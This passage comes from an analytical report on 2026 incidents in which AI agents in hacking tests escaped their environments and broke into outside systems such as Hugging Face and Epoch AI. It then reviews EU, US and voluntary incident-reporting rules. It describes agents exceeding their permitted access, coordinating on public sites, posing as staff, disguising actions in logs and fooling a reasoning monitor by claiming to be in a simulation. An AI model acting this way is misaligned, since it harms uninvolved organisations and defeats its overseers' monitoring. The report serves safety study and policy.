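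METR had unusually good access, with about 1,300 full transcripts, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI excluded the events of May, its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to the conclusions. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

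The independent account therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but does not explain why people let the test continue on 27 June. Only OpenAI has given an account of that decision, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. Investigations should examine the decisions of staff who receive a warning just as closely.

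Investigators of AI incidents have an advantage over those who work from wreckage only as long as the logs remain accurate. METR found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, an agent had disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see.

### Whether the events had a common cause

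Irregular, an outside company, built the tests in all four Anthropic cases. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

Other developers may have had the same problem. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Blaze Media, links Irregular's test networks to models from OpenAI and Meta as well. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that OpenAI said the incidents involving Irregular and the British institute were separate from the July attack. That attack started inside OpenAI's own closed environment, so the contractor cannot explain it. The British institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so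 a misconfiguration does not explain that case either.

Impossible tasks appear in more of the cases. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. In at least two of the Claude incidents, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its practice target.

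This is only a correlation, but an experiment supports it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several public models, did nothing as bad. Tasks that reward cheating are not quite the same as impossible tasks, though cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task.

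### Whether finding and sharing them sooner would have helped

The January break-in is the clearest missed opportunity. It involved the same contractor and the same kind of misconfiguration as the later Claude incidents, which began about three months later. If Anthropic had found it promptly and got Irregular to check its networks, the other three incidents would probably not have happened. This is an inference, because the published accounts do not establish that a single faulty setting caused all four.

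Unlike in most of the industrial cases, nobody had noticed the closest earlier event. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. In its April campaign to strengthen security, it had overlooked tests run by outside companies.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began searching its own logs on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet eight weeks before the disclosure. Announcing this in May would have been too late to prevent the April incidents, but it might have prevented later ones, which the OECD entry dates as late as July.

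However, a competitor might well have ignored it, because in May OpenAI knew of no victim. Airlines, too, have learned mainly from near misses whose danger was already obvious. OpenAI could have made a response more likely by describing the conditions that others should check for, such as blocked tasks and shared services.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It covered 141,006 runs but missed a separate group that also had internet access, which included the January case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. The second search found all four known incidents, but it could still have missed one of an unfamiliar type.

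### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It then restricted network access and extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This pause rule is the change most relevant to the failure on 27 June, when the test continued by default. After the Institute release, Union Carbide made a similar promise about sounding the alarm.

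OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI designed that monitoring after studying the attack, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. Anthropic also tested its monitors on its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but those that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

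Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It now asks outside testers to:

- verify before every test that the environment is sealed
- confirm that the task is solvable
- tell the model what it may and may not touch
- watch the run as it happens and stop it if the model strays

More monitoring will not help if people dismiss what it finds. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for repair. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed the flags on some faulty environments as false alarms.

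Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and took some encouragement from the newest model, which had stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had restarted that model from points in the log, and the model kept attacking in most of the repeat runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

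Investigators can estimate the conditional probability of an accident involving an AI agent by repeating the event, which nobody could do for the night at Davis-Besse to see how often the crew would have caught the valve. Anthropic built a simulated version of the malicious-package case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. These figures are uncertain because a model may behave differently in a real setting, but they indicate the danger better than the single run in which one model happened to stop.

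### Precursors or test failures

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, counts it as a benefit that organisations discovered weaknesses during controlled tests, before criminals could use similar techniques widely. The safeguards in public products also matter. OpenAI found that its production settings could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym, and Anthropic says the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied closely.

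Describing these incidents as "found and corrected" overstates how promptly they were detected. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

The case for treating these events as precursors of something worse is based on how the agents behaved. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, both useful qualities in a product. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, in more sophisticated attacks than the one in July. Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in the company's simulation.

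The number of disclosures is weaker evidence that the danger was rising, because developers found several cases only when they began to look. The July search provides a denominator, which histories of industrial accidents usually lack. Agents attacked outsiders in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies to hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

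The October event suggests that better testing has not solved the problem. The Polish site GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that a company called Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. The model's built-in safeguards were on. About 40 agents searched Epoch AI's website for a way in, shared methods on their own message board and posed as Epoch AI's staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this.

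The instruction never to give up was extreme, and the reported attempts to break in were not on the scale of the July attack. But a careless customer could write a similar instruction, so the same conditions could arise outside laboratories. The events are best treated as precursors to more unintended break-ins; the evidence that they point to a much larger disaster is weaker. Anthropic had published its advice on isolation and live monitoring seven weeks earlier, but had asked only testers of its own models to follow it. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, 13 days after the agents first scanned Epoch AI's site.

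## Rules for reporting AI incidents and near misses

US law may not have required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the state laws on AI incidents arguably did not cover the attack, although it harmed another company.

An event that does no damage is even less likely to qualify. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, and an agent escapes the test environment and logs in to a university's server. A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff stop the agent before it reads or changes anything. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the leaking well under Sedco 711 hurt nobody either, so rules meant to prevent AI accidents ought to bring such an event to somebody's attention.

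### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains two reporting duties. Both apply to a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
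- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must have happened, which rules out most near misses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, so a company may not know whether a harm is serious enough to report.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and damage to infrastructure. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 73 will probably cover few systems before then.

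The Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that the draft misses harm that builds up over many small steps or between several agents. Texas City was similar, in that no single start-up before the explosion looked like an incident.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving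 the incident.

The invented event might count as a cybersecurity breach, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and the Act also exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

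The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but did not report that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that independent researchers made the targeting public, and OpenAI could not confirm their claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

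In a third case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July to a German wiki for software developers, which they used as a message board. TNW says OpenAI reported this case, but Euractiv says it did not. The confusion may come from a Commission spokesman's statement. In ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), he confirms receiving an incident report from OpenAI but does not say which incident it described. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI has reported only the most serious of the three.

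### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both laws and a similar one in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

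The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, which according to Arnold and Llerena ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but an event must meet three conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
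3. It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack arguably met the first two conditions, but that the third would have been the hardest to meet. They also object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, until someone investigates. The law therefore makes reporting depend on facts that the report was supposed to reveal.

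California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Outsiders cannot yet use official figures to check how developers interpret the definition.

### Voluntary arrangements

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "AI hazard" for near misses, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. If harm results, it uses the term "AI incident". The invented event is a hazard, but the definition creates no duty to report it. The OECD's monitor searches the web for news stories about AI incidents.

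The AI Incident Database depends heavily on the press, and journalists are unlikely to hear of a near miss in which a developer stopped an AI agent within a minute. Anyone can submit an alleged case of harm or near harm, and editors decide what to publish. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information people need to learn from an event.

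Some developers publish their own near misses. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. In one, agents that could not share files with each other put them on the public internet. In another, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, that incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

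Any OpenAI employee can now flag an event for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, so the university in the example could wait longest for a public account.

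Developers also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has had an agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats since 2025. But Anthropic began searching its logs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026, so it apparently received no useful warning through the agreement about what OpenAI had seen in May.

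In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules working first.

| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would the invented event be reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | No: no harm, and not a high-risk system |
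| EU, Article 55 and the code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Doubtful: no harm, and the model is not on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act | State government | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reasons |
| OECD definitions | Nobody | None | It counts as a hazard, but nobody has to report it |
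| AI Incident Database | The public | None | Yes, if somebody makes it public first |
| OpenAI's framework | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or none | Probably, if the model is OpenAI's and its managers agree |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | Depends on the agreement | Possibly, as a vulnerability or threat |
| US–China channel | The other government | Depends on the governments | Not by the developer |

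Even a more harmful version of the event might not have to be reported. If the agent had wiped the university's research data, the EU's definition might have covered the harm, but the doubt about unreleased models would remain. In California, the loss of data would not be enough to require a report, because nobody was injured and the damage would be far below $1 billion. If the agent had also disguised what it was doing, the developer would still have to decide whether the event showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

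### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices and discuss when each option works, but they don't recommend any one design. The last column below applies their findings to AI near misses.

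| Choice | Options | What suits near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, kept apart from any system that imposes penalties |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments | Several groups reporting to a body they trust |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, with protection for details that attackers could use |
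| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses, and serious hazards too |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary, though a narrow mandate is possible |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential or anonymous for individuals |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with everyone who runs similar systems |

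The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. An engineer is less likely to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that might fine the company for it. For this reason, few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

The US rail industry had little success copying aviation's voluntary reporting system, which is the usual model for AI. NASA runs both systems, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined the rail one, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might also stay away, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the aviation programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. But a regulator would have to persuade only a handful of leading AI developers, rather than 800 companies.

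Mandatory reporting works better for serious harm. By one estimate, manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices, because the law requires it. A study found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent where companies had to notify state attorneys general of data breaches.

Companies also exploit gaps in definitions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts of such data even when the thief also took the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole. An exemption for unreleased models could similarly let a developer leave out the systems it tests with the fewest safeguards.

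Information about an event may also be scattered across several sources. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories all report harm from pesticides. The database on dam failures combines records from government programmes, engineers and private collections. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study of aircraft striking wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent. But too many separate systems are hard to combine. US cybersecurity has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

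Wei and Heim's evidence on near misses is less convincing. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, so near misses offer more material to study than harmful incidents do. Wei and Heim also cite Jones and colleagues for the claim that fewer near misses can mean fewer accidents, but that study cannot separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety improvements. They did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

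### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three kinds of reporting under one set of national standards. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to report what they see. CSET found that health care's reliance on voluntary reports had produced incomplete data that nobody could compare. CSET also recommends that an independent agency investigate the causes of major incidents, as the NTSB does in transport.

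The events of 2026 support this combination. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU, but outside researchers exposed what OpenAI's agents had done on the wiki and RubyGems. Cases that no outsider had reported then came to light through OpenAI's voluntary framework.

The EU has parts of such a system. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with AI companies and another channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. The public has a complaints form, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. So if agents misused a website, its owner could not use the form to complain that the developer had failed to report the misuse.

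Arnold and Llerena would expand companies' reporting duties to cover any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or shows that safeguards failed. The invented event would qualify at least because safeguards failed. In return, they would make reporting easier by letting developers send a short notice first and the details later, and include less urgent events in a periodic report.

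They also list what a report should contain, including how secure the test environment was, what the developer had told the agents to do, and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. For the Hugging Face attack, a truthful answer to the last question would have revealed the events of May and June. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

### What the accident record adds

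A reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices the event, so no deadline could have helped with the January break-in before Anthropic discovered it in August. Developers therefore need to keep logs and search them, starting with tests that use reduced safeguards. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but Anthropic would have lost the evidence of the break-in if it had deleted its test logs after six months.

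Reporting rules should also require someone to analyse each report by a set date. Dunn's warning at Babcock and Wilcox went unresolved for over a year because nobody had to decide whether he was right. METR could study the Hugging Face attack only by invitation and within limits that OpenAI set. An agency with a right of access could also have asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The lesson then has to reach other developers. Union Carbide kept its West Virginia survey from its Bhopal plant, and Transocean sent its advisory to a manager who was on holiday. A report to a regulator could also fail to reach the developers who need it. The regulator should send urgent findings to a named person and a deputy at each developer, and ask for a reply. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act already lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries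 under suitable agreements.

Developers should also have to record what they did in response, and somebody should check that record. The works manager at Bhopal claimed the plant had made every improvement called for in the 1982 survey, but workers later washed pipes without the metal plates the survey had recommended. The EU's final reports could provide such a record if the AI Office verifies them.

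Even under good reporting rules, a report may come too late to stop an attack. OpenAI's staff noticed agents on the internet around 26 May, so a report due within 15 days would have arrived by about 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. But a report on the alarm of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was under way. A rule requiring OpenAI to stop the test at once would have helped more.

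### Differences between AI and industry

AI models change much faster than reactors or aircraft. The manufacturer had 18 months between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island to warn its customers, whereas the Hugging Face attack came less than seven weeks after agents had reached the internet. By the time a regulator finishes studying one model's behaviour, the developer may have replaced it. Reports will stay useful longer if they cover the conditions around the model, such as a connection left open or a task that nobody can solve, because the next model may face them too.

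Nobody can score AI near misses as the NRC scores nuclear ones, because nobody has listed the safeguards that remain once an agent is loose on the internet. Anthropic's simulations can estimate how often a model would attack again, but not how likely an attack is to become a disaster. Regulators should therefore use simple thresholds, such as whether an agent crossed a boundary set by its developer, and revise these thresholds as they learn more.

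AI incidents are easier to learn from in other ways. Logs can be complete, whereas the flight recorder on the Eastwind aircraft did not measure the rudder. Copies of a model share its faults, so a near miss involving one copy is evidence about all of them. At the rate Anthropic found in its July search, a million similar test runs would produce about 43 attacks on outsiders.

This similarity also makes a remedy quicker to apply. Airlines had six years to replace the Boeing 737's rudder system, but a developer can update every copy of a model on its own servers at once. It cannot update copies that other people have downloaded, so warnings about those copies also need to reach their users.

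### Volume, secrecy and liability

If developers had to report every suspicious transcript, regulators could receive far more reports than they could read. Anthropic's second log search flagged 9.2 million transcripts as suspicious, or 2.3 million for each of the four serious incidents. Developers should therefore review suspicious transcripts themselves and report only confirmed cases. An inspector should check a random sample of the cases they dismiss, because Anthropic's own reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings.

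Reports could also teach attackers how to escape from a test environment or misuse a model. A developer can limit this risk by first telling whoever can fix the flaw, then warning other developers, and publishing the technical details last. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw behind the June takeover before it told the public. However, Wei and Heim note that unsafe behaviour in a model can be harder to correct than an ordinary software flaw, so a developer that waits for a complete fix might keep the behaviour secret indefinitely. The developer could still warn others that agents given impossible tasks had searched shared services for a way out. This warning would help people who run tests while giving attackers little they could use.

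Liability is the hardest objection to answer. Written reports carry the same legal risk for AI developers as for chemical companies, and a regulator might also halt a product. In one survey, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. But that protection should end if a developer hides an event or reports the same fault every month without fixing it.
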